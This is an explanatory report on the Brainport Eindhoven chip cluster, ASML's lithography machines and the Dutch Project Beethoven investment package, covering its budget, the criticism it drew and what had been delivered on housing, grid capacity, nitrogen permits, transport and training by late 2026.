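# North Brabant and Brainport Eindhoven: ASML, Project Beethoven and export controls on chip machines

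## The Eindhoven chip cluster and the machines ASML builds

Brainport Eindhoven is a high-tech region in the south-east of North Brabant, a Dutch province on the Belgian border. Its centre is Eindhoven, a city of roughly 250,000 people. ASML, based in the adjoining town of Veldhoven, is the largest maker of lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. It is also the only company that sells the type of machine needed to make the most advanced chips. Because of that position, the Dutch state helps ASML grow, through the €2.51 billion package of March 2024 called Project Beethoven, and restricts which machines the company may ship to China.

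Brainport is the name of both the region and the partnership that promotes it. The region consists of 21 municipalities with a joint administrative body, Metropoolregio Eindhoven, and had 819,117 residents on 1 January 2026, according to Metropoolregio Eindhoven's *Programmabegroting 2027* (2026). The Brainport Foundation sets the partnership's course. Companies, knowledge institutions and governments each fill five seats on its board, according to Gemeente Veldhoven's *Governance Stichting Brainport/Brainport Development NV* (2024). Brainport Development, the regional economic development company, carries out the plans. Its public shareholders pay its basic costs, while companies and institutions contribute several times that amount through individual programmes. The mayor of Eindhoven chairs the foundation. Brainport Eindhoven has listed a member of ASML's management board among the other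 members, next to executives of Philips and the industrial group VDL, so ASML, by far the largest business in the region, helps to set its strategy.

### From Philips to ASML and NXP

The cluster grew out of Philips, an electronics company that began making light bulbs in Eindhoven in 1891. In the 1970s Philips provided nearly half of the region's jobs, according to *Verkenning diversificatiestrategie Brainport High Tech Systems & Materials-ecosysteem*, an October 2025 strategy study by Brainport Development. Philips engineers were also developing a lithography machine, but finishing it would have taken a large investment while the company was cutting costs. In 1984 Philips moved the work into a joint venture with ASM International, a Dutch supplier of other chipmaking equipment, and that venture became ASML.

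ASML started without the capital or time to make every part itself, so it bought lenses, motors and other modules from outside firms and kept the design and final assembly. This division of labour still shapes the region. Its first machine, the PAS 2000, failed because it moved the wafer with oil pressure and the oil tended to leak. ASM International withdrew, and by early 1988 Philips was reportedly thinking of closing the venture. The breakthrough came in 1991 with the PAS 5500. Technicians could replace its modules at the customer's factory, so chipmakers lost less production time to repairs. By 2002 ASML was the largest lithography supplier, ahead of Nikon and Canon of Japan. Today it develops and assembles machines in Veldhoven, employs about 44,000 people worldwide and had sales of €32.7 billion in 2025.

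NXP, which makes chips rather than chipmaking machines, was the semiconductor division of Philips until 2006, when Philips sold about 80% of it to private-equity investors. NXP has its headquarters in Eindhoven and mainly supplies carmakers and industrial customers. Its Dutch factory is in Nijmegen, outside the region. Philips moved its head office to Amsterdam and now concentrates on medical equipment, which it still develops and builds in Best, just outside Eindhoven.

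Eindhoven University of Technology (TU/e) trains engineers and doctoral researchers in fields that all these companies recruit from, such as applied physics, mechanical engineering and electrical engineering. TU/e considers turning research into companies its third core task, alongside teaching and research. According to Brainport Development's *Jaarplan 2026*, the university's holding company had 62 spin-offs in its portfolio in 2024, nine of them new. The graduates probably matter more to ASML than the start-ups do. Technicians come largely from two other schools with seats on the foundation's board, Fontys (applied sciences) and Summa College (vocational training).

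### How light prints a chip

A lithography machine is essentially a projector that shrinks the image. According to ASML's *Lithography principles*, light from the source first hits a mask, a plate with the pattern for one layer of the chip. The optics then shrink the pattern and focus it onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The machine shifts the wafer slightly and prints the next copy, until the wafer is full. Other machines develop the coating and etch the pattern into the material below. The wafer then returns for its next layer, and a chip goes through dozens of these rounds.

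How fine the pattern can be depends on a formula that engineers call the Rayleigh criterion:

CD = k1 × λ / NA

ASML's *The Rayleigh criterion* defines CD as the critical dimension, the smallest feature the machine can print, and λ as the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, expresses how much light the optics can collect. k1 stands for everything else in the process, such as the coating and the design of the mask, and cannot fall below 0.25. A chipmaker who wants finer features therefore has to shorten the wavelength, enlarge the aperture or lower k1.

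ASML sells machines for two ranges of wavelength. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines of the most precise type use light of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use 13.5 nm, according to ASML's *Light & lasers*. ASML's *Lenses & mirrors* gives the apertures: 1.35 for the best DUV machines and 0.33 for the standard EUV machine. With k1 at its floor in both cases, the formula yields:

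- Immersion DUV: 0.25 × 193 / 1.35 ≈ 36 nm
- EUV: 0.25 × 13.5 / 0.33 ≈ 10 nm

EUV light has a wavelength about 14 times shorter than the light in immersion DUV machines, but EUV optics have a numerical aperture about four times smaller, so resolution improves by a factor of about 3.5. ASML's newest EUV machines, called High NA, raise the numerical aperture to 0.55 and lower the theoretical resolution limit to about 6 nm.

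In practice, DUV is very near its limit. The 38 nm resolution that ASML gives for 193 nm light implies a k1 of about 0.27. Chipmakers can still get below 38 nm by splitting a dense pattern over two or more exposures, but this takes longer, costs more and creates more chances of error. The technique matters for export controls because it lets a factory without EUV make more advanced chips than a single DUV exposure would allow.

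The "immersion" in immersion DUV is a layer of water between the last lens and the wafer. Numerical aperture equals the refractive index of the medium above the wafer times the sine of the widest angle at which light arrives. In air the index is about 1, so the aperture cannot exceed 1. Water has an index of about 1.44 at this wavelength, which made an aperture of 1.35 possible. ASML developed the technique in 2003.

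EUV required a different kind of machine because most materials, including glass, absorb EUV light. The optics therefore consist of mirrors in a vacuum, each with more than 100 thin layers. According to ASML, the light source shoots droplets of molten tin at 70 metres per second. A weak laser pulse flattens each droplet, and a much stronger pulse turns it into a plasma that gives off EUV light. ASML began studying EUV in 1997 and had a commercially viable machine only in the late 2010s. The machine is Dutch but contains a good deal of American technology. During its development, ASML joined a consortium with Intel that built on research by the US Department of Energy, and bought Cymer, the American maker of its light sources. It also sold stakes to its customers Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

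### Which chips need which machine

Only the finest layers of the most advanced chips need EUV. Those chips are the newest processors, known as advanced logic, and the newest DRAM, a computer's working memory. ASML designed High NA for use from the 2 nm generation of logic chips onwards; "2 nm" is the generation's name, not a measurement of any part of the chip. Immersion DUV prints many of the other layers in those chips and the critical layers of less advanced ones. Older DUV machines without water are enough for many of the chips in cars and household appliances.

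AI raises demand for ASML's expensive EUV machines. An AI data centre runs on advanced processors with large amounts of fast DRAM beside them, and chipmakers need EUV to make both. In October 2025, ASML's management told investors that it expected new AI commitments to lead to investment in advanced logic and DRAM (ASML, 2025). By July 2026, customers had booked nearly all of ASML's EUV capacity through the end of 2027, as Sterling reported in *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion*. The buyers are chipmakers such as TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix, Micron and Intel, which are adding capacity to meet demand from Nvidia, OpenAI, Google and others.

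ASML's sales are now limited largely by how many machines it can build. ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 standard EUV machines and 130 immersion DUV machines. It planned to raise both by 30% for 2027, to about 85 and 170, and was looking into a further 30% for 2028. Building more machines requires more floor space, staff and parts. ASML has begun to build a second campus in Eindhoven, BIC North, but the parts have to come from other companies.

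### The suppliers, and what a move would cost

Brainport Development calculates that ASML added €11.96 billion of value to the regional economy in 2024, or 22% of the total. ASML's 13 largest suppliers in the region get an average of 40% of their sales from the company, so a slump there would hurt them badly. Their work for ASML added another €2.24 billion of value, and their work for other customers added €3.39 billion.

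The Dutch government has used a larger number. In its letter to parliament of 28 March 2024, which appears in the Tweede Kamer's *Innovatiebeleid* (2024), the cabinet wrote that for every job at ASML there are 2.5 full-time jobs in the supply chain. It offered this as an illustration, gave no source and did not say where the jobs are. At that ratio, ASML's roughly 23,000 jobs in the region in 2024 would mean some 57,000 supply-chain jobs, but in the same letter the cabinet put the whole Dutch semiconductor workforce, including ASML, at just over 53,000. Either many of the supply-chain jobs are abroad or the two counts use different definitions.

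The ratio of supplier jobs to ASML jobs looks much lower within the region. The growth plans behind Project Beethoven assume 20,000 extra jobs at ASML by 2030 or 2032 and about 6,000 at regional suppliers, or 0.3 supplier jobs for each new ASML job. Although this is a forecast of growth rather than a count of existing jobs, it is the better guide to what Eindhoven's suppliers stand to gain.

Even on the lower figure, a departure would hurt both the region and ASML. The region would lose its largest source of income, and suppliers would lose a customer for parts that few others buy. ASML would have to find thousands of experienced engineers elsewhere, and either persuade its suppliers to follow or work with them at a distance. It already does the latter with ZEISS, which has supplied its optics from Germany since the late 1980s. But a machine whose parts must be positioned to within a nanometre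 is hard to assemble with new people and new suppliers, and a delay would be expensive because customers are waiting for every machine.

These costs make moving ASML's existing factories far harder than building the next one elsewhere. In 2024 ASML threatened to leave Veldhoven as it was and build its extra capacity in another country. The Dutch government was bargaining over this growth, and its position was weaker than the dense supplier network might suggest.

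### Who decides what

No single authority can give ASML the land, roads and permits it needs. The state pays for national infrastructure and most education, and grants export licences. The province contracts the region's bus services and shares responsibility with the state for nature policy, on which many building permits depend. Municipal councils decide on land use. For BIC North, the councils of Best, Oirschot and Eindhoven and the province all had to take decisions before building could legally start, according to Metropoolregio Eindhoven's *Terugkoppeling BO Brainport 27 mei 2026* (2026).

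These governments meet twice a year in the BO Brainport, short for Bestuurlijk Overleg, or administrative consultation. It dates from the coalition agreement of December 2021, which ranked Brainport with Amsterdam and Rotterdam as a "mainport", a hub of national importance. The minister of Economic Affairs chairs the meeting, and the ministers for housing, education, climate and infrastructure take part. The province, Eindhoven's mayor and alderman for the economy, and the director of Brainport Development represent the region. The BO Brainport monitors agreements and settles disputes, but it cannot spend money until Parliament approves the state's share and the provincial and municipal councils approve theirs. In May 2026 the province asked for help with the running costs of new bus lines but received none, because the national funds for transport and for water management had a combined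 shortfall of about €80 billion.

The Dutch state and the region made two large agreements before Project Beethoven. Under one of them, the Regional Deal of 2018–2025, they invested €479 million in 26 projects, according to Brainport Eindhoven (2026). The money went to integrated photonics (chips that work with light), practical training for students, a sports park in Helmond and the national swimming centre in Eindhoven. The deal was meant to support innovation and quality of life, and it did little to make physical room for a much larger ASML.

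The Brainport deal of November 2022 was more than three times as large, at €1.6 billion, and dealt with access to homes and workplaces. Brainport Eindhoven's *Brainport Deal infrastructure 2022* lists a better railway station, new public transport routes, fast cycle paths and mobility hubs, where travellers switch between kinds of transport. The investments were to support 50,000 new homes by 2030. According to the economy minister's answer to a member of parliament in Zeedijk and Adriaansens's *Vragen van lid Zeedijk* (2024), private companies paid a third of the region's share, and the deal contained no money for training the engineers and technicians that the chip industry was short of.

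## What Project Beethoven pays for and what the state expected in return

### ASML's warnings in early 2024

In January 2024 Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, warned that the company might expand outside the Netherlands. ASML wanted to double its Dutch production, and Wennink said it could do so in the Netherlands "but also somewhere else" (Tamminga, 2024, *Het vestigingsklimaat is bijzaak. Het politieke klimaat zit ASML dwars*).

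Geert Wilders's anti-immigration party won the general election of November 2023, and all the parties likely to enter the next government had campaigned against migration, according to *Dutch chipmakers ASML and NXP Semiconductors among those unsettled* (Jacob and Koc, 2024). About 40% of ASML's 23,000 employees in the Netherlands were foreign. During the coalition talks, ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, warned at a press conference that if the country shut out immigrants and foreign students, it should accept the consequences.

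On 6 March the newspaper De Telegraaf revealed that several ministries were working on a plan, code-named Operation Beethoven, to keep ASML in the Netherlands. Sterling reported in *Dutch government scrambling to keep ASML in Netherlands* that the economy minister, Micky Adriaansens, did not know whether ASML would leave. She said the company wanted to grow so much that it put pressure on the region's infrastructure. De Telegraaf, citing one source, named France as a possible site for an expansion.

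Some of ASML's complaints were about staff. Parties in the coalition talks were considering a limit on foreign students, and in 2023 parliament had voted to phase down a tax break for skilled workers from abroad. ASML also said that the government had invested too little in the Eindhoven area's motorways, housing and electricity grid, according to Reuters' *Dutch will spend $2.7 billion on improving infrastructure to keep ASML*. Wennink also complained of growing regulation. ASML wanted to build, and a Dutch project needs a nature permit if its nitrogen emissions may harm protected habitats. At a technology conference that March, Wennink said ASML had not yet concluded that it could "grow responsibly in the Netherlands". The trade news site DIGITIMES reported that five of the six members of parliament invited had stayed away.

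ASML was not threatening to close its factories in Veldhoven. On the day the cabinet presented its package, the company told Reuters that it had to decide where to grow, not whether to stay. Wennink's successor, Christophe Fouquet, said in Bloomberg's *ASML CEO says migration is key to success and has to continue* (2024) that ASML did not "at all consider" moving a large part of its operations abroad.

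### The budget

The caretaker cabinet of Mark Rutte presented Project Beethoven on 28 March 2024. The money is set out in the Beethoven covenant, the Dutch government's *Convenant Rijk en regio investeringen in ondernemingsklimaat microchipsector* (2024), an agreement with the province and the Brainport Foundation. Its tables add up as follows, in millions of euros up to and including 2030:

| Part | Purpose | State | Region and companies | Total |
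|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talent | Training plan for the chip industry | 450 | 225 | 675 |
| Talent | Techkwadraat, a technology programme in schools | 352 | 0 | 352 |
| Talent | Subtotal | 802 | 225 | 1,027 |
| Mobility | Transport hub at Eindhoven Central station | – | – | 198 |
| Mobility | Rapid bus route to Veldhoven (HOV4) | – | – | 157 |
| Mobility | A2/N2 motorway, Brainport bus line and north-western access | – | – | 503 |
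| Mobility | Local hubs, cycle routes and schemes with employers | – | – | 200 |
| Mobility | Subtotal | 718 | 340 | 1,058 |
| Housing | 17,000 homes and 2,280 student units | 122.5 | 122.5 | 245 |
| Housing | Improvements to two large building areas | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Housing | Subtotal | 212.5 | 212.5 | 425 |
| All | | 1,732.5 | 777.5 | 2,510 |

The covenant gives the state and regional shares only for the mobility money as a whole, not for each project. Part of the money expands projects from the 2022 Brainport deal. The €198 million for the station pays for a fully sunken version of the hub, and the HOV4 money pays for an extra tunnel entrance on the bus route to De Run, the part of Veldhoven where ASML has its head office.

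The planners calculated the main housing contribution from a fixed average amount per unit:

- 17,000 homes × €10,000 = €170 million
- 2,280 student units × €33,000 ≈ €75 million

Together that is about €245 million. The other €180 million goes to the area around the station and the HOV4 route, for greenery, water and other public works that generate no revenue. The contribution of €10,000 per home helps cover the shortfall in a building plan that would otherwise lose money, but developers and buyers still pay most of the cost. The 17,000 homes are in addition to the 45,130 that the state and the region had already agreed on, which brings the target for 2030 to just over 62,000. The package does not include the roughly €150 million that the region expected to need for school buildings.

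The budget has no line for electricity, although Reuters listed the grid among the things the money would improve. The covenant promises a study of future demand and help for Brainport Development to deal with the most urgent cases of grid congestion, a shortage of network capacity that delays new connections. If congestion blocks strategic investments by ASML, the state and the region will look for a solution using temporary local power generation or storage.

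The cabinet made few firm commitments on tax and foreign students. It told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that it would look for other ways to fund the changes members had made to the 2024 tax plan. It also pointed to a bill on international students that would let universities seek permission to teach some technical courses in English. The cut to the tax break for foreign staff was later reversed. In the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2025), members still disagreed about whether the cut or its reversal had made Dutch policy unstable.

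### What the €2.51 billion figure includes

The headline figure is larger than the new money for Eindhoven because it includes Techkwadraat, a national programme that gives primary and secondary pupils more contact with technology in the hope that more will choose technical courses. The National Growth Fund, a state fund for long-term investment, had recently awarded the programme €352 million through its normal procedure, €206 million of that conditionally. Techkwadraat therefore did not depend on ASML's warning, and most primary pupils will not finish a technical degree until well after 2030. Without it, the package comes to €2,158 million and the state's share to about €1,380 million.

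Four regions share the state's €450 million for training: Brainport, Delft, Twente and Groningen. The minister expected relatively more to go to Brainport because most of the chip industry is there, and the cabinet later based the division on the industry's stated demand for staff, according to the Tweede Kamer (2024). In March 2024 the cabinet wrote that chip companies and their suppliers would need 72,000 extra people by 2030, but in May 2025 its successor told the Tweede Kamer that the sector expected to need 38,000 extra technically trained people by then. The two figures may count different groups, but the gap makes it hard to judge whether €450 million is enough.

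The headline figure includes €503 million, a fifth of the total, for a transport scheme that planners had yet to design. It combines changes to the A2/N2 motorway around Eindhoven with a rapid bus line along it and better access to the north-west of the city, where the Brainport Industries Campus is. The covenant uses the money to start a formal study, which must first choose a preferred option. The amount came from an earlier study and the region's own estimates, so the final cost could differ a good deal.

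Transport and housing around Eindhoven account for €1,483 million, or 59% of the package. Of this, €980 million is for projects other than the motorway and bus scheme. These projects were further advanced, and the region needed many of them whether or not ASML expanded.

### Where the money comes from

The cabinet took €1,279 million of the state's €1,732 million from the Growth Fund's budgets for 2024, 2025 and 2026, according to the financial overview it sent to the Eerste Kamer, the upper house of parliament. Including Techkwadraat, which is also a Growth Fund programme, the fund provided about 94% of the state's contribution. The remaining €100 million or so came from the national transport fund and two existing housing schemes.

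From 2031 the state adds a permanent €80.5 million a year. Half a million of this pays for a platform where the government and the chip industry consult each other. The other €80 million is for regular school and university funding and student grants, because the cabinet expects more students. The ministries of education and economic affairs each pay half. Adriaansens told the member of parliament Zeedijk that the education ministry's half would come partly from lower general funding for vocational schools, universities and the Dutch research council NWO, and that the economic affairs ministry's half would come, for the time being, from a scheme for joint research by companies and public institutions.

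The covenant does not say how much of the region's €778 million companies must pay. If they again paid a third of the region's share for transport and housing, as under the 2022 deal, they would contribute about €184 million. Adriaansens agreed that the chip industry should contribute significantly, but left the region to negotiate the amount for transport and housing.

### What ASML owes in return

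ASML has no legal duty to invest or stay in exchange for the package. The Dutch government's *Investeringen in ondernemingsklimaat microchipsector* (2024), a letter to ASML dated 28 March, sets out six offers. Four concern training, space and housing, taxation, and a national agenda for the chip industry. The other two are continued talks in the BO Brainport and more coordination on export controls. In return, the ministers express the "hope and expectation" that ASML will carry out its expansion in the Netherlands and keep its legal, tax and actual headquarters there. The letter does not mention a minimum investment, a number of jobs, a deadline or a penalty.

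Under the covenant's last clause, the signatories cannot enforce the agreements in court. A party that wants to withdraw must first consult the others in the BO Brainport, and if they find no solution within three months, it can give three months' notice. Otherwise the covenant runs until 31 December 2034. Parliament, the province, the municipalities and the private contributors still had to approve their shares. The covenant is dated 28 March 2024, but on 21 June the minister wrote that the parties had yet to sign it because the chair of the Brainport Foundation was still collecting the region's approvals.

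Zeedijk asked why ASML, NXP and Philips had not signed separately. Adriaansens answered that the covenant describes what the state and the regional governments will do and who pays for it, so companies did not need to sign it, and that the Brainport Foundation already represented them. This answer explains why ASML's name is missing from the covenant, but not why the state did not ask the company for a commitment in a separate contract.

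European law may partly explain why the money goes to roads, homes and training rather than to ASML. In Leiden University's *ASML threatening to move abroad for no good reason* (2024), the tax law professor Jan van de Streek argued that tax advantages for a single company would be unlawful state aid. Houtzager's *Project Beethoven* (2024) notes that the United States and China chose to subsidise leading chip companies directly, while the EU heavily regulates such subsidies. Spending on roads, homes and training avoids much of this difficulty because they are open to everyone, but it also leaves the state with no subsidy to reclaim if ASML builds elsewhere.

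The Dutch government based the package on the industry's current investment plans and announced that it would adjust its own commitment if those plans changed. It could therefore slow later projects if ASML did not expand, though the homes and bus routes already built would remain useful to the region.

### Objections to the package

Some critics thought the cabinet was giving in to pressure from one company. In *Vragen van de leden Sneller, Podt (beiden D66) en Inge van Dijk*, Sneller, Podt and Van Dijk (March 2024) warned against short-term "panic football" and asked for a long-term investment policy, though they also asked whether the minister agreed that ASML's departure had to be prevented at all costs. Van de Streek said that ASML paid only 15% tax on its profits and was crying "crocodile tears". That is a fair reply to ASML's complaints about tax, but Project Beethoven does not give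 the company its own tax rate.

Tamminga argued more broadly that multinationals normally spread their factories and research over several countries, and that the Netherlands had no reason to panic as long as ASML's main operations stayed in Veldhoven. The region was already short of homes, schools and roads, so helping ASML expand there would make the shortages worse. Tamminga preferred general support for research and for entrepreneurs who might start the next ASML.

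The cabinet answered that other chip companies faced the same obstacles and that the industry mattered to Europe's economic security. More than half of the package's money also goes to the shortages Tamminga described, though it may not relieve them if new staff arrive before the homes and roads are ready. ASML's own statements support Tamminga on the risk of a complete departure. They do not show whether the next expansion was worth €2.51 billion in public and private spending, and the cabinet did not publish a calculation of that with the package.

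The use of the Growth Fund drew a different complaint. The fund began with €20 billion for five years, according to its advisory committee, the Adviescommissie Nationaal Groeifonds. In *Beethoven and the cheese slicer*, De With (2024) called the package a great step forward but said it only partly replaced the €5 billion to €8 billion that the fund would otherwise still have invested. De With wrote that the government had paused the fund and "plundered" it for purposes unrelated to competitiveness. In July 2026 the fund was investing €11 billion in 50 projects, according to the Dutch government's *Aanvullende advisering Nationaal Groeifondsprojecten (inclusief reactie kabinet) zomer 2026* (2026). That is consistent with the complaint that much of the original budget never reached such projects.

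The cabinet replied that Beethoven matched the fund's purpose of strengthening the country's future earning power. That is a reasonable defence of the roads, since the fund was meant for infrastructure as well as knowledge and research. It is a weaker defence of the procedure, because only Techkwadraat is marked in the cabinet's overview as having gone through the fund's regular application and assessment.

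A consortium of 64 parties had prepared ChipNL, a research programme on chip design, packaging and equipment, for the fund's fourth round, but the government then withdrew that option. In January 2025 the consortium presented the programme anyway, with €315 million in private commitments, and asked the state to contribute. In September 2025 Thijssen, a member of parliament for the left-wing GroenLinks-PvdA, complained that the cabinet still had not secured lasting funding for it. Martens-America of the liberal VVD answered that her party would rather give companies room to invest in research themselves than rely on subsidies.

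In a May 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government conceded that Beethoven deals with the conditions for growth and contains no investment in the sector's capacity to innovate and compete. It contrasted this with public programmes of $52 billion in the United States and $65 billion in Japan. Houtzager argues that spending on infrastructure achieves a result comparable to that of direct subsidies, but offers little evidence. The claim is most plausible for ASML, which can pay for its own research and had named staff, transport, housing and electricity as its bottlenecks. It is much less plausible for young chip companies, which need capital before they can benefit from better infrastructure.

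The package also did not secure enough electricity or room for nitrogen emissions. The government called both essential in the same letter but was still exploring solutions. Thijssen gave the example of Thermo Fisher, which makes electron microscopes and supplies parts to ASML. Thijssen said the company wanted to invest in the Netherlands but went to Hungary because it could not get enough electricity.

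Wennink took up these gaps after leaving ASML, when the cabinet asked for independent advice on the Dutch investment climate. Rapport Wennink (2025), published on 12 December 2025, recommends a national investment bank with at least €10 billion in working capital, a €2 billion agency for breakthrough innovation, and a plan to reduce nitrogen emissions that would hold up in court. According to *De route naar nieuwe welvaart*, a critical column in Wynia's Week that calls the plan state capitalism at citizens' expense, the report cites estimates by Rabobank and the research institute TNO of €150 billion and €187 billion in investment. These sums are far larger than Beethoven's, though they cover the whole economy.

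In the Dutch government's *Semicon Visie 2035* (2026), the economy minister called the advice a clear confirmation of the existing approach to the chip industry, but accepted that the Netherlands and Europe would have to do more. Academic criticism was milder than the column's but applied more directly to Beethoven. ESB's *Rapport Wennink kent blinde vlekken die effectiviteit kunnen ondermijnen* (2025) supports the investment plan but describes the emphasis on established companies and clusters as a blind spot. Project Beethoven has the same emphasis, because the cabinet based it on the growth plans of an industry in which ASML is by far the largest company.

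## What has been delivered: ASML's new campus, homes, power and training

By late 2026 ASML had begun building its second campus in Eindhoven, but the projects around it were much further behind. Builders had finished about a third of the planned homes, the largest road scheme was still being studied, and the electricity network in two parts of the region had no capacity for new customers.

### From letter of intent to building site

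In April 2024, within weeks of Project Beethoven's presentation, ASML signed a letter of intent with the city of Eindhoven for a large expansion at BIC North, between the airport and the A2 motorway. In January 2025 the city bought part of the campus to keep long-term control of its development, according to Techzine's *ASML to build large new campus in Eindhoven* (2026). The city council approved the new zoning plan 35 to 6 in March 2026. Six of the nine landowners had accepted the city's offer, and the council authorised the city to take the other three to court. The province also granted a nitrogen permit, as Roos reported in *ASML's BIC expansion gets the final green light* (2026).

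ASML broke ground on 8 September 2026. Three days later the city and the company presented their land deal (Omroep Brabant, *ASML legt 171 miljoen euro neer bij gemeente Eindhoven voor uitbreiding*, 2026). ASML wanted to buy the land, but the city's rules did not allow that, so it gets a perpetual lease. It pays €85.7 million for the first half of the site and will pay the same for the second half within a few years. ASML said the price followed an independent valuation. The company also made agreements about building heights, noise and vibration with the airport and the armed forces, which fly and train next door.

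The first phase of ASML's new campus is now smaller and due later. In March 2026, ASML wanted 5,000 employees on the campus by early 2028. In its September announcement, ASML (2026) expected to complete the first phase in 2029, with room for at least 3,000, and gave no reason for the change. Omroep Brabant still reported that the first part would open in 2028, so some buildings may open before the whole phase is complete.

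The figure of 20,000 workplaces is the site's potential capacity, although local politicians often treat it as a number of new jobs. ASML says the campus could hold that many people in the long term, "depending on future requirements". The first phase is mainly for teams moving from existing sites, so its opening will create few jobs directly, though it will free up space in Veldhoven. Xinhua's *ASML starts building new manufacturing campus to meet growing demand* (2026) reports that in January 2026 ASML announced about 1,700 job cuts, mostly in the Netherlands, despite record annual results. That is about 4% of its worldwide workforce. A company can need more factory space while cutting staff, but the cuts are a good reason not to read 20,000 as a forecast.

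### Electricity

In September 2025 the economy minister promised to do everything possible to get enough power to ASML's campus by 1 January 2028, according to Ministerie van Economische Zaken's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025). The region's larger solution is a new high-voltage station at Wijchen and a line to Oss to carry its power into Brabant. The national grid operator TenneT is 90% certain that both will be ready in 2036, eight years after the target date for ASML's campus. In November 2025 the search for a site for the station was only just starting, according to Karremans's *Beantwoording Kamervragen over de uitvoering van Project Beethoven* (2025).

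The regional grid operator, Enexis, ran out of capacity long before that. Since 1 July 2026 it has put all new requests at two substations, Eindhoven-West and Helmond-Zuid, on a waiting list. Metropoolregio Eindhoven's *Voortgang regionale aanpak netcongestie* (2026) reports that this connection pause affects all or part of eight municipalities, including Eindhoven, Helmond and Veldhoven, and that more substations are close to their limits.

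ASML does not have to queue for grid capacity. Under the rules that took effect on the same day, grid operators may no longer reserve capacity for small users such as new homes, and ASML has priority over them, according to Omroep Brabant's *Grootste partij trekt aan de bel over groei ASML* (2026). Even with priority, ASML still needs its physical connection to be ready in time. The first phase is now due in 2029, so a short delay beyond January 2028 would probably do less harm than under the March plan.

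For everyone else, the state, the region and the grid operators are trying to get more capacity from the existing grid. They are looking for sites for batteries or gas turbines that could help at peak times, and have selected 20 companies for a trial in managing demand. In September they started a crisis approach for nine critical parts of the Brabant grid, according to Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Rijk en Noord-Brabant starten crisisaanpak voor kritieke delen van het elektriciteitsnet* (2026).

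In November they added five more areas and began pilots of ways to build homes where the grid has little spare capacity. Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Brabant breidt crisisaanpak netcongestie uit en start pilots voor netbewuste woningbouw* (2026) lists one of these in Eindhoven and one in Helmond. A week later the province chose a preferred route for an underground cable from Eindhoven Oost to Maarheeze, according to Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Aanpak netcongestie* (2026). The cable should relieve the grid in the south-east of Brabant, but the province has yet to make a final decision on the route.

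### Nitrogen

Many nature areas in Brabant already receive more nitrogen than they can tolerate, so the province can rarely permit a project that adds to it. The province used a special arrangement for ASML, citing the worldwide strategic importance of the company's machines. Woodland improvements in the Kempen, south-west of Eindhoven, are meant to compensate for the damage. EU nature law allows such an exception if a project has no less harmful alternative, serves an overriding public interest and compensates for the harm. Few housing projects or smaller companies can make as strong a case as ASML, the only maker of EUV machines.

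The others depend on a general fall in nitrogen pollution. In October 2025 the state and the region concluded that pollution was falling too slowly and that national and provincial measures were not enough to allow new permits. They then drew up "Brainport Open", a plan for extra measures to restore nature around Eindhoven faster so that the province can grant permits again. The agriculture minister responded positively in May 2026, and the partners aimed to turn the outline into a programme by the end of the year, according to Metropoolregio Eindhoven.

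In October 2026 the cabinet set aside €123 million for nature in the region. Nieuws.nl's *123 miljoen voor natuurherstel Brainport-regio* (2026) reported that the ministry did not yet know how it would spend the money when the minister announced it. The ministry also wrote that many of the Beethoven plans were stuck because they lacked the nature permits they needed. In November the cabinet worked out its national nitrogen policy further. The province welcomed this but expected to need additional measures of its own, according to Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Reactie provincie op verdere uitwerking stikstofplannen* (2026).

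### Homes

The region has to complete about 62,000 homes between 2022 and the end of 2030, including the 17,000 that Beethoven added. By July 2026, halfway through that period, it had completed just over 20,000, or roughly 4,500 a year. Reaching the target would take about 9,000 a year from then on. The completed total includes two years before the package existed, and it does not show how many homes are due to Beethoven.

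The full electricity grid makes a doubling of the pace of housebuilding unlikely. Metropoolregio Eindhoven calculated that, without extra measures, about 20,000 of the homes still to be built by 2030 might not get a connection. If none of those were connected, the region would end up with around 42,000 new homes. From 2031 to 2036, almost all housebuilding could stop. Omroep Brabant gave a higher estimate in October, saying that 75% of the region's building plans could not go ahead in the coming years unless someone found a solution soon.

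Money is a smaller problem for now. In May 2026 the state pointed out that plenty of the region's WMRE housing subsidy was still available. The state and the region agreed to improve the number and quality of applications, which suggests that municipalities had submitted too few good ones. Some of the 21 municipalities are short of staff and expertise, and the region has set up an organisation to help them carry out projects. The region complained that in autumn 2025 the state had rejected applications from Best, Deurne and Geldrop-Mierlo under another housing scheme.

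### Transport

Karremans told parliament in November 2025 that all the agreed infrastructure projects were going ahead. For the most expensive item, the A2/N2 motorway with its bus line and north-western access, this meant only that a study had begun. The projects were at very different stages:

| Project | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|
| Buses on the motorway's hard shoulder | In service by October 2026 |
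| Smaller road and cycle links | Work under way in October 2026 |
| Transport hub at Eindhoven Central | Preferred option chosen by October 2026 |
| Rapid bus route to Veldhoven (HOV4) | Moving towards a final design in September 2025 |
| A2/N2, Brainport bus line and north-western access | Study, begun in May 2025 |
| A58 motorway, Tilburg–Eindhoven | Preparations for a restart in 2027 |

On 16 October 2026 the cabinet announced €740 million for the station's railway facilities, the transport hub, the A2/N2, the A58 and the Brainport bus line. The state pays €635 million, and the province and the city of Eindhoven pay €105 million. Cursor's *Government allocates 740 million euros to improve Brainport* (2026) calls these new investments, but Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Aangekondigd investeringspakket Rijk maakt verdere investeringen in infrastructuur Brainportregio mogelijk* (2026) states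 that the money funds existing Beethoven agreements, so it would be wrong to add the whole amount to the €2.51 billion. Part of it may still be extra, because the covenant's transport budget has no separate line for the A58 or for railway facilities.

The announcement was still good news for the region. The shortfall in the national transport fund forced the cabinet to choose between projects across the country, and Stijn Smeulders, a member of the provincial executive, said Brainport was one of the few regions to come out well.

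### Training

The Eindhoven region will receive €275 million of the state's €450 million for chip training, as Cursor reported in *Eindhoven receives 275 million euros for chip eduction*. TU/e, Fontys and Summa College drew up a joint plan for the money, which the state pays in stages after assessing the plans. The region had received its first funds by September 2025. The four chip regions are using their funds to create semiconductor courses, offer more internships and recruit students. Summa started an orientation programme in which students take lessons from several technical courses. The regions also began a joint campaign to attract bachelor's students from abroad to Dutch master's programmes.

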